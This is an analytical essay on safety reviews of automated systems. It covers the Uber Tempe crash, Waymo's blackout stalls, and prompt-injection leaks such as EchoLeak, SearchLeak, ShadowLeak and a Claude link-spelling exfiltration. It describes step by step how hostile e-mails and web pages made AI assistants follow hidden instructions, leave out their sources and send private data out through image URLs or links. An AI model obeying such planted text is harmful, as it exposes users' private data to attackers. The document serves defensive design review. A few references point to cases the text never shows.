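An attacker can exploit the trust between agents without contacting the agent that does the damage. Security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated this on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the US government and others, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. Several flaws involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to tools and exchange data.

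One agent reads a malicious instruction and passes it to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent might have refused the same request from an unknown source, but it accepts it from another agent on its team. In some cases the attacker can then reach internal services that are not accessible from outside. A flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, while one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. Google's tool could follow a redirect to an internal address without properly checking where it led, so Google restricted the addresses the tool could contact.

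Mohiuddin calls this type of attack "protocol pivoting". Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection, which seems right. But a reviewer who looks for prompt injection only where outside material enters the system could miss the second agent. The data flow diagram needs a trust boundary between the two agents, even if the same company owns both, and the second agent's tools need to check each request regardless of who sent it.

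## Automated cars in situations their designers did not plan for

Developers of an automated car usually define the conditions in which it is supposed to drive itself, such as the types of road, the area, the speeds, the weather and the time of day. These conditions are called its operational design domain. A design-stage reviewer can ask what happens when the car leaves this domain and whether the definition omits anything that matters inside it.

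In 2018 Uber was testing automated cars in Tempe, Arizona. The cars could drive themselves by day or night, but only on routes Uber had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and the car was on a mapped route, within its speed limit, so it was operating under the conditions Uber had set. Those conditions covered the road and the weather but not what other people might do on the road.

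### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash mainly from the car's records. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

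| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the left lane and still | No change |
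| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
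| 0.02 | – | – | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, which gave the software plenty of warning that something was there. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car.

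### Why the software could not predict her path

Uber's software recorded each object's earlier positions to help predict where the object was going, but it stopped using them whenever the object's classification changed.

Suppose the lidar locates the woman twice, half a second apart. At walking pace, she has moved about 70 centimetres sideways, enough to show that she is crossing the road. But if her classification changes from "vehicle" to "unknown object" between the two readings, the software treats the second reading as a new object, so it has only one position and cannot calculate her speed.

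The software filled such gaps with assumptions about what each type of object was likely to do. It could assume that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was. For more than four seconds, these assumptions led the software to predict that the woman would stay out of the car's path.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted that she would cross the road even if it had. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and away from crosswalks the software did not include crossing the road among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could still predict a crossing from someone's movements, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

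These choices made each other worse. If the software had kept her earlier positions, the wrong classifications would have mattered less, because it could have detected her sideways movement however it classified her.

### Late braking and a single operator

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there, so the software held back the brakes for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit. This gave the software time to check the hazard or find another path, and the operator time to take over. But the operator got no alert when the second began, so she lacked the feedback she needed, as did the Google engineers who never heard about the planned quota reduction.

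After that second, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited both the braking force and how quickly it could build up. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash. Removing the delay alone would have done little, and most of the lost time came from the earlier mistakes about the woman's path.

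The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's design switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation with a dummy on a closed track, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

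The last safeguard was the operator. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to test more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

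The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A design reviewer would probably give Uber's choices more weight. Research on automation has repeatedly found that people are bad at watching for rare failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber also had direct evidence of the problem. In the year before the crash, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though it rarely checked video from the cameras facing them.

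### What Uber's plans could have revealed

A reviewer could have found most of these weaknesses without a road test. The design specified that the software would discard an object's history when it changed the object's classification, assume no goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and hold back the brakes without alerting anyone. The decisions to switch off Volvo's system and remove the second operator were also on record. A reviewer who considered them together could have noticed that the remaining safeguard in an emergency was one person, who also had to operate a tablet.

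Uber's training programme used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare operators for people who cross away from crosswalks. Anyone who compared the training with the list of goals the software could assign to pedestrians would have noticed that the list left out this kind of crossing.

Other facts required driving, or at least tests with real sensors. The plans could not show that the car's software would classify a woman with a bicycle at night alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. They also could not show how many false alarms the car would produce without the one-second delay, or how long operators actually looked away from the road. Uber's cars had already travelled this route about 50,000 times, so the company had many chances to collect such information.

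Hindsight makes these weaknesses easier to spot, as it did with Google's outage. But people often cross city streets away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then, its software kept an object's history, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer delayed braking. The car would now brake hard even if braking could only soften a collision. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Uber again put two people in the car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

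In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber already knew which situation the software had to handle. Uber left the business in early 2021, when it sold the unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

### Two standards for finding unplanned conditions

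Conventional safety engineering for cars concentrates on faults, such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in its full version in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as specified. It sorts situations by whether the designers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For Uber's car, the four groups might have looked like this:

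| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the designers | The car ahead brakes suddenly | A pedestrian waits at a crosswalk |
| Unknown to the designers | A woman pushing a bicycle crosses at night and her classification keeps changing | Someone in a dinosaur costume stands on the pavement |

The designers try to reduce the risk from known hazards by changing the design or restricting where and when the car operates. To find unknown hazards, they combine analysis of the design with simulations, track tests and road driving, and they keep watching for new ones after the car goes on sale. The standard's methods of analysis include STPA, the method that Google uses.

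Engineers look for weaknesses in the design and conditions that could trigger them. ISO 21448 distinguishes gaps in the specification from limits on performance. Uber's missing goal for pedestrians was a gap in the specification that a reviewer could find by reading a document, while the unstable classification was a limit on performance that someone had to measure.

This approach doesn't require anyone to imagine the exact accident. A reviewer who knew that the system erased an object's history when it reclassified the object could have asked what kinds of object are hard to classify. Examples include a person with a bicycle, a person in a wheelchair, and someone carrying a large cardboard box. The engineers could then have tested several of these on a closed track.

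UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, but it doesn't prescribe a particular road test. It also requires an independent assessment of the argument. Once the cars are in use, developers have to measure whether their assumptions still hold.

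If Uber had claimed in a safety case that the operator would take over in time, it would have needed evidence. The videos from its own cars would have been an obvious source, and they would have weakened the claim.

Both standards came too late for Uber's designers in 2018. Developers also can't use them to determine how many unknown hazards remain, since a long search that finds nothing new may have covered the wrong places. The standards are most useful for exposing the assumptions a design depends on, including those about the people who are supposed to help when the software has low confidence.

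### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

By 2025 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was carrying passengers in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car encounters a situation it can't resolve, it can send a question to a human agent working remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents don't continuously watch the cars, and the driving software can reject their advice.

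On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a human agent to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the traffic jams.

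Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had stopped 1,593 times in the affected area, for at least two minutes each time, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Some cars must have stopped more than once, because the company told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of its cars entered the area. Some reports mistakenly treat 1,593 as the number of stalled cars.

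SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times.

The city could call Waymo on a special telephone line for emergency services, but this backup failed too. City staff made 31 calls, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo blamed these delays too on the surge in requests. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor eventually texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo stopped offering rides at 6 p.m.

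CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. If it happened, extra agents could not have helped the cars without a connection.

### How a small team can suddenly have too much to do

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their cars request help. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented, apart from the 70 agents and 3,000 cars.

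Suppose each car sends the agents a question every 90 minutes on average, and an agent needs one minute to answer it. The fleet sends about 33 questions a minute, and the agents can answer 70. If the cars send questions independently, random variation would push the total above 70 in a minute less than once in a century. Based on these figures, Waymo might even seem to have more agents than it needs.

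Suppose a power cut leaves 300 of the cars in an area with dark traffic lights. After each answer, a car drives for five minutes, reaches another dark light and sends another question. If the agents answered promptly, each car would send a question every six minutes, so the 300 cars would send 50 a minute. The other 2,700 cars would send another 30, for a total of 80 a minute, but the agents can answer only 70.

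If they answer the other cars first, they have time for 40 questions a minute from the dark area. Each of the 300 cars there gets an answer every 7.5 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 2.5, so about 100 cars are stopped at any moment.

| Situation | Questions per minute with prompt answers | Time to get an answer | Cars waiting in the dark area |
|---|---|---|---|
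| 30 cars in the dark area | 38 | 1 minute | 5 |
| 300 cars | 80 | 2.5 minutes | 100 |
| 600 cars | 127 | 9 minutes | 380 |
| 300 cars, and each answer takes an agent 1.5 minutes | 76 | 13 minutes | 220 |
| 300 cars and twice as many agents | 80 | 1 minute | 50 |
| 300 cars that ask at only one dark light in ten | 36 | 1 minute | 6 |

The manager wrongly assumed that the cars' requests would be independent. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to send a request at the same time. The two language models that read the same malicious e-mail had a similar weakness.

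Once the agents are overloaded, small changes have large effects. If the number of cars in the dark area doubles from 300 to 600, the wait more than triples. If the agents take half a minute longer over each answer, the wait grows from 2.5 minutes to 13. Answers could easily take that much longer in a real power cut, because a crowded junction with police officers directing traffic is harder to assess than an empty one, and the waiting cars add to the crowding.

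The cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that an agent may have to free one car before another can move. This is difficult if the remote assistance handles each car separately.

The table also suggests that doubling the number of agents would get rid of the queue but still leave 50 cars waiting for answers at any moment. Making the cars ask for help less often works better and needs no extra staff. Waymo did something similar after the outage by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. But people then check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether this is safe depends on how often the agents had been correcting the cars, which Waymo didn't report in its account of the outage.

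### What a reviewer could have asked Waymo

The cars had a plan for dark traffic lights, and a reviewer looking at a single car might have concluded that it could handle a power cut. But the plan couldn't handle hundreds of cars requesting help at once. An operational design domain that describes only the conditions around one car leaves out this kind of limit. A reviewer would have to define some conditions for the whole fleet, such as how many cars can need an agent in the same ten minutes.

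Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the shortage of help, but the software also contributed, because it created the demand for agents. A reviewer who examined the software and the staffing separately could have approved both.

The architecture contained enough information for a reviewer to ask what would happen if many traffic lights failed at once. One substation supplied many traffic lights, the cars asked people for confirmation, and the number of people was limited. A car also stayed in the road while it waited. Hundreds of stopped cars are a hazard for ambulances and fire engines in a city that is already short of working traffic lights. Engineers often treat stopping as the safe response when an automated car is unsure, and it usually is for one car on a quiet street.

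To estimate how long the cars would wait, a reviewer would have needed road data on how often cars requested checks at dark traffic lights and how long the responses took. Waymo could have collected this during the smaller power cuts and used it to calculate what would happen in a larger one. Knowing only that the checks had worked in the smaller power cuts was much less informative. In the example, a power cut that affects 30 cars causes no extra delay, so it gives no sign of what would happen with 300.

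Waymo could also have tested its agents with a drill, using simulated cars to send them, within ten minutes, a few hundred requests from an earlier power cut, and measured the delays. The drill would have been especially worthwhile in San Francisco, where an earthquake could knock out the traffic lights, damage the roads and overload the mobile network at once.

### Waymo after the outage

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and described several changes. The company had updated the cars' software, revised how its staff respond to power cuts, improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first, and given the people who answer the emergency line more training. But the representatives would not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for such incidents, so an outsider could not repeat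 the calculation above with real numbers.

A California law gave companies until July 2026 to have a telephone line that connects emergency services with a person within 30 seconds. The law sets a clear standard for the line that failed in December, but another blackout could overload it again if the company staffs it only for an ordinary day. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

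The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities. Its cars still get stuck in unusual conditions. In November, several stalled when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

The traffic jam after the city's fireworks on 4 July resembled the blackout more closely. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck, and that some ran out of power and needed a tow. One car's empty battery is a minor problem, but this jam was draining many batteries at the same time.

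## How an outsider's e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Reviewers also have to think about people who send a system bad data on purpose, although nobody was trying to stop the cars in the Waymo case. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's e-mails, files and chats, had a flaw called EchoLeak. An outsider could have used it to steal some of that information by sending an employee a single e-mail.

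Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in their case study *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. The details came out on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

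### Where the e-mail went

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim Labs' own account. Suppose an employee wants to know how much parental leave the company offers. The data would move like this:

1. A stranger sends the employee an e-mail, which waits in the mailbox.
2. The employee asks Copilot about parental leave. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant text, and picks out the stranger's e-mail along with some internal documents.
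3. Copilot gives the model the question, the e-mail and the documents as one input.
4. The model follows instructions in the e-mail. It writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes private data from the documents.
5. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically requests the image.
6. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which contacts the attacker's server. The server records the address, and the attacker reads the data from it.

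Copilot's search chose text by relevance, so it could pick an outsider's e-mail over the company's own documents. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing one long e-mail that covered many workplace topics.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the e-mail, but people who have Copilot ask it questions all the time.

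### Four safeguards and their assumptions

The attack had to get past four safeguards, each of which depended on an assumption:

| Safeguard | Assumption | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks text that looks like a prompt injection | Malicious instructions look different from ordinary business e-mail | The e-mail read like a request to its human recipient |
| A filter removes outside links and images from answers | The filter recognises every way of writing a link | The filter missed an alternative notation |
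| The browser loads images only from approved addresses | Approved addresses don't pass data on to anyone else | A Teams service fetched pages from any address it received |
| Copilot shows which sources it used | A manipulated model still reports its sources | The model obeyed an instruction to leave out the e-mail |

The source references were the weakest safeguard, because they relied on the model that the attacker was already manipulating. They also appeared in the same answer as the image, so even an accurate reference would probably have come too late to prevent the leak.

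Microsoft (2025) divides defences against prompt injection into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It prefers deterministic defences where possible. The classifier is probabilistic, and the browser's list of approved addresses is deterministic. EchoLeak got past both. The browser refused every address that wasn't on the list, but the list restricted only where the first request went, and the data left Microsoft in the second.

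### Following one sentence from end to end

Four competent teams could have checked these safeguards and approved all of them. One team would measure how many known attacks the classifier catches, another would confirm that ordinary links are removed from the answers, and a third would check that reputable companies own the approved addresses. The fourth team, the developers of the Teams service, would see that their tool fetches web pages as intended, but they might not know that Copilot's browser page trusts it.

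Even someone who considers the safeguards together could underestimate the risk by multiplying their failure rates. If three safeguards each stop 95% of attacks, multiplying suggests that only one attack in 8,000 will succeed (0.05³). But an attacker can work on one safeguard at a time. Once somebody has found gaps in the link filter and the address list, those gaps work every time. Only the classifier is left, and one e-mail in 20 would get past it. The attacker can also keep rewording the e-mail.

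A reviewer could instead trace one sentence written by a stranger through the diagram, asking at each step what private data it is combined with, what it can influence, and whether anyone outside could observe the result. In Copilot, the sentence and private data are combined in the model's input. Microsoft's red team advises assuming that the model may then write anything, so the reviewer next asks what the browser would do with the worst possible answer. It would request an image from any approved address. The reviewer then checks whether any of those addresses forwards requests, which leads to the Teams service. The reviewer can get this far without knowing how to fool the classifier.

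The design would have shown most, but not all, of this path. The list that Ravia reproduces has almost 30 different entries, some of which cover many services. Someone would have had to look up or test what each service does with a request. Aim Labs first found a SharePoint service that worked only if the employee accepted an invitation, then found the Teams service after some tedious searching.

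Hindsight helps here too, but less than in the earlier cases, because this type of leak was already well known. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 13 earlier examples from April 2023 to December 2024, including one in Microsoft Copilot, so a reviewer in 2024 had good reason to ask where Copilot's images came from.

### The same path with different parts

Closing one gap may leave the rest of the path in place. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another Microsoft 365 Copilot leak, which the security company Varonis disclosed a year after EchoLeak. This time the untrusted text arrived in a web link that the employee had to click. Copilot made its answers harmless only after it had finished writing them, but the browser displayed them as they arrived, so it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing's image search, which fetched the image from the attacker's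 server.

The list of approved addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Anyone who responded to EchoLeak by checking what each listed address did with a request could have found this route before Varonis did.

Other companies have had similar trouble with approved addresses. The Salesforce and Claude examples below come from Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

| Product | Approved address | Why it wasn't safe |
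|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | A Teams service | It fetched pages from other addresses |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | An old Salesforce domain | The registration had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own service for developers | An attacker could have files uploaded to the attacker's account there |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Bing's image search | It fetched images from other addresses |

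In each case, the owner had approved an address because of the name attached to it. A reviewer also needs to know who can use the service at that address, what the service does with the data it receives, and whether the company still owns the domain.

Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and instructing the model never to obey it, which they say could have blocked EchoLeak. This claim is too confident, because the model might obey the marked text anyway, and Microsoft classifies the technique as probabilistic. They also propose restricting access according to where data came from and tightening the list of approved addresses. These changes depend less on the model's behaviour.

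In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) looks for "cut sets", combinations of controls that together close every route to a harm. Blocking the Teams service closes one route. Preventing the browser from loading images from addresses the model wrote closes the Teams, SharePoint and Bing routes, but an employee could still click on a malicious link.

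### Why EchoLeak got two scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both rated the attack as easy as the standard allows and the loss of confidentiality as high. The public record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), shows that they disagreed on two other entries.

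One is scope, which changes if a flaw in one component does harm in another that has separate control over access. The other is integrity, which suffers if an attacker can alter data. Putting each combination into the CVSS formula shows how much they matter:

| Scope | Harm to integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (US database) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
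| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The record doesn't give reasons for the entries. The scope entries probably differ because Microsoft treated Copilot and the data it exposed as separate systems, while the database treated them as one. Microsoft may also have counted the attacker's influence on Copilot's answer as harm to integrity. If so, much of the difference between the scores comes from where each assessor drew a trust boundary, and neither score is simply a mistake.

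Microsoft and the database also disagreed about SearchLeak, but this time Microsoft's score was lower. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a 6.5 from Microsoft, which still labelled the flaw critical, and a 7.5 from the database. Under the formula, requiring a click is enough to lower a 7.5 to a 6.5, which may explain the gap. A reviewer who uses such scores to compare designs, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, should check the entries behind them.

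### A leak from OpenAI's servers

EchoLeak's first request came from the employee's browser, but in ShadowLeak the data reached the attacker without passing through the customer's equipment. The security company Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI in June 2025. The flaw was in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts as well as the web.

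The attack again started with an e-mail from a stranger. When the user asked for a report on recent e-mails, the agent read that e-mail, copied personal details from another message and opened a web address that contained them. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the agent refused the first attempts, but the researchers kept revising the e-mail until the attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

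| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | An outsider's e-mail | An outsider's e-mail |
| Way out | An image in the displayed answer | A page the agent opened |
| Where the request started | The employee's browser | OpenAI's servers |
| Limits on the address | A list of approved addresses | Radware found no comparable limit |

A company that monitors its employees' browsers and internet traffic could not have seen ShadowLeak's request, which is why Radware considers this type of leak more dangerous. The practical difference from EchoLeak is limited, because EchoLeak's request went to a Microsoft address that most security teams would have ignored. But a company could at least have searched its records for EchoLeak's request afterwards.

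A customer's reviewer therefore needs a diagram that extends beyond the customer's network. The reviewer must ask the provider which addresses the agent can contact from the provider's servers and who logs those requests. If the provider won't answer, the customer can still decide not to connect the agent to the company's e-mail.

Radware, which sells protection for agents, recommends cleaning up e-mails before the agent reads them and continuously checking that the agent's actions match what the user asked for. With both measures in place, the agent can still send private data to strangers. Limiting the addresses it can contact would deal with that more directly.

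### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

Five days after Aim Labs published EchoLeak, the programmer Simon Willison described the general danger as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use a prompt injection to steal the data. In Willison's view, the reliable remedy is to remove one of the three.

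Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent has to be supervised by a person or checked in some other reliable way. In Meta's example of an e-mail assistant, the designers could let it read only e-mails from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each message to anyone who isn't a trusted recipient.

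Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. This matters for the expense assistant because a hotel could steal money by redirecting a refund to its own account, without stealing any information. Meta's property covers this theft because the assistant can make payments, but Willison's doesn't.

Limiting an agent to two properties doesn't make it safe, either. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objects that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. For example, instructions on a malicious web page could make it delete a public website. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to other precautions such as least privilege.

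The rule also works only if the designers recognise every way that data can leave the system. Data could leave Copilot through the display of an image, but designers who looked only at a list of its tools might have concluded that it couldn't communicate with outsiders, because it couldn't send e-mails by itself.

In 2026 Ayush Paul found a less obvious way to leak data through Claude's tool for reading web pages. Anthropic, Claude's developer, had stopped the model from making up web addresses, but it could still follow links on pages it had read. A malicious site contained one link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Each address was harmless, but the order of the requests revealed the name. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links it found on web pages.

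The rule and the tracing exercise therefore work best together. A reviewer can apply the rule in a few minutes to see whether a dangerous path is likely, then trace the untrusted data to find that path.

### Does the rule condemn useful assistants?

One objection is that an assistant is useful largely because it has all three properties. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the rule restricts what agents can do. For example, an assistant that answers customers' e-mails has to read what strangers write, look up customer records and send replies.

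The objection is weak for Copilot. Employees want it to search their e-mails and files, but hardly anyone needs its answers to load images from a stranger's server, so users would lose almost nothing if Microsoft removed that ability. Willison also considers the route by which data leaves usually the easiest part to restrict. Users would lose more if Microsoft removed the untrusted input. Aim Labs says customers could have set Copilot to ignore outside e-mails, but then it couldn't have summarised a supplier's offer. Ravia, however, writes that no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack.

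The objection is stronger when the agent's job is to communicate with outsiders. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT gives some idea of what users would lose. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. That would have blocked the route ShadowLeak used to send data out. But The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the user gives up most of ChatGPT's abilities as an agent. It also reports that OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that nothing can leak, partly because connected apps may offer another route. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode.

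Meta's alternative, human approval of risky actions, can fail too. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent, and each was asked once to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of them refused. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of these commands.

Better models and checks may eventually make the rule unnecessary. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test the same coding agent, made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection using 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automatic check. This is a big improvement on the systems of 2025. However, even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, about 4% of attacks could still work, and real attackers look for attacks that work, as Radware did, rather than choosing at random.

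A designer can still build an agent that needs all three properties by limiting how they combine. The developer of the booking platform, for example, could give the agent access to one customer's record at a time and let it reply only to the address in that record. An injected instruction could still cause a rude or false reply, but it couldn't send one customer's data to another. Some architectures, such as CaMeL, go further and enforce limits on what untrusted data can make an agent do.

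## CaMeL, an agent redesigned to keep untrusted data from choosing its actions

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is a design for agents that read untrusted text without letting it control their actions. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which is associated with Google DeepMind. They assumed, as Microsoft's red team advises, that attackers will sometimes fool the language model, and changed the system around the model so that attackers gain less by fooling it.

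CaMeL builds on an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which was to split an agent into two models so that the one that can act never reads untrusted text. The other model reads that text but can't act. Debenedetti and colleagues added a record of where each piece of data came from and a program that controls the actions.

### One request, from meeting notes to e-mail

Suppose an employee types, "Send the draft budget to Bob. His address is in the notes from Monday's meeting." An ordinary agent would open the notes, and anything in them could influence what it did next. CaMeL divides the work differently, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain:

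1. A planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which opens the notes, finds Bob's address, opens the budget and e-mails it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and keeps their text away from the planning model.
3. A reading model receives the notes and looks for Bob's address. It has no tools, so all it can do is return an answer.
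4. The interpreter stores the address, along with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the e-mail, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the action, its inputs and their records, then allows or refuses the action.

The records for this request might look like this:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | A shared file | Everyone at the meeting |
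| Bob's address | The notes, through the reading model | Everyone at the meeting |
| Draft budget | The employee's own files | The employee, Bob and the finance director |

Suppose a supplier who attended the meeting adds a malicious line to the notes. If the line is an instruction to forward all the company's contracts, the agent won't forward them, because the program has no step that opens the contracts and the planning model never receives the line.

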